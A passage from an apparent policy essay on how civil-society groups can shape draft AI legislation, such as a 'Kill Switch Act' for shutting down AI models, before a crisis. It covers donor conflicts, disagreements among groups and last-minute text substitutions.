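Civil-society groups can reduce the companies' advantage most easily before a crisis, when there is time to read a draft closely. A civil liberties group would probably have noticed that orders under the Kill Switch Act never expire. A patients' association would ask who keeps a hospital running when its AI model is shut down, and an independent evaluator would ask why the bill leaves out testing. The bill's sponsors could settle all three points quickly, months before anyone needed the power.

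Civil society groups that help with drafting would still lack the companies' test results, so they might argue for a threshold that developers know is useless. The groups also disagree with each other. MIRI wants to stop the most advanced training, while a civil liberties group may fear the surveillance of computing that a ban would require. Many AI policy groups depend on a few wealthy donors, some with a stake in the industry, so drafts should name who paid for them.

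Party leaders can also replace a negotiated text just before the vote, as they did with the PATRIOT Act. No drafting process can prevent that, but if the earlier draft is public, with each group's objections attached, legislators can at least compare the two texts and see which safeguards were removed.
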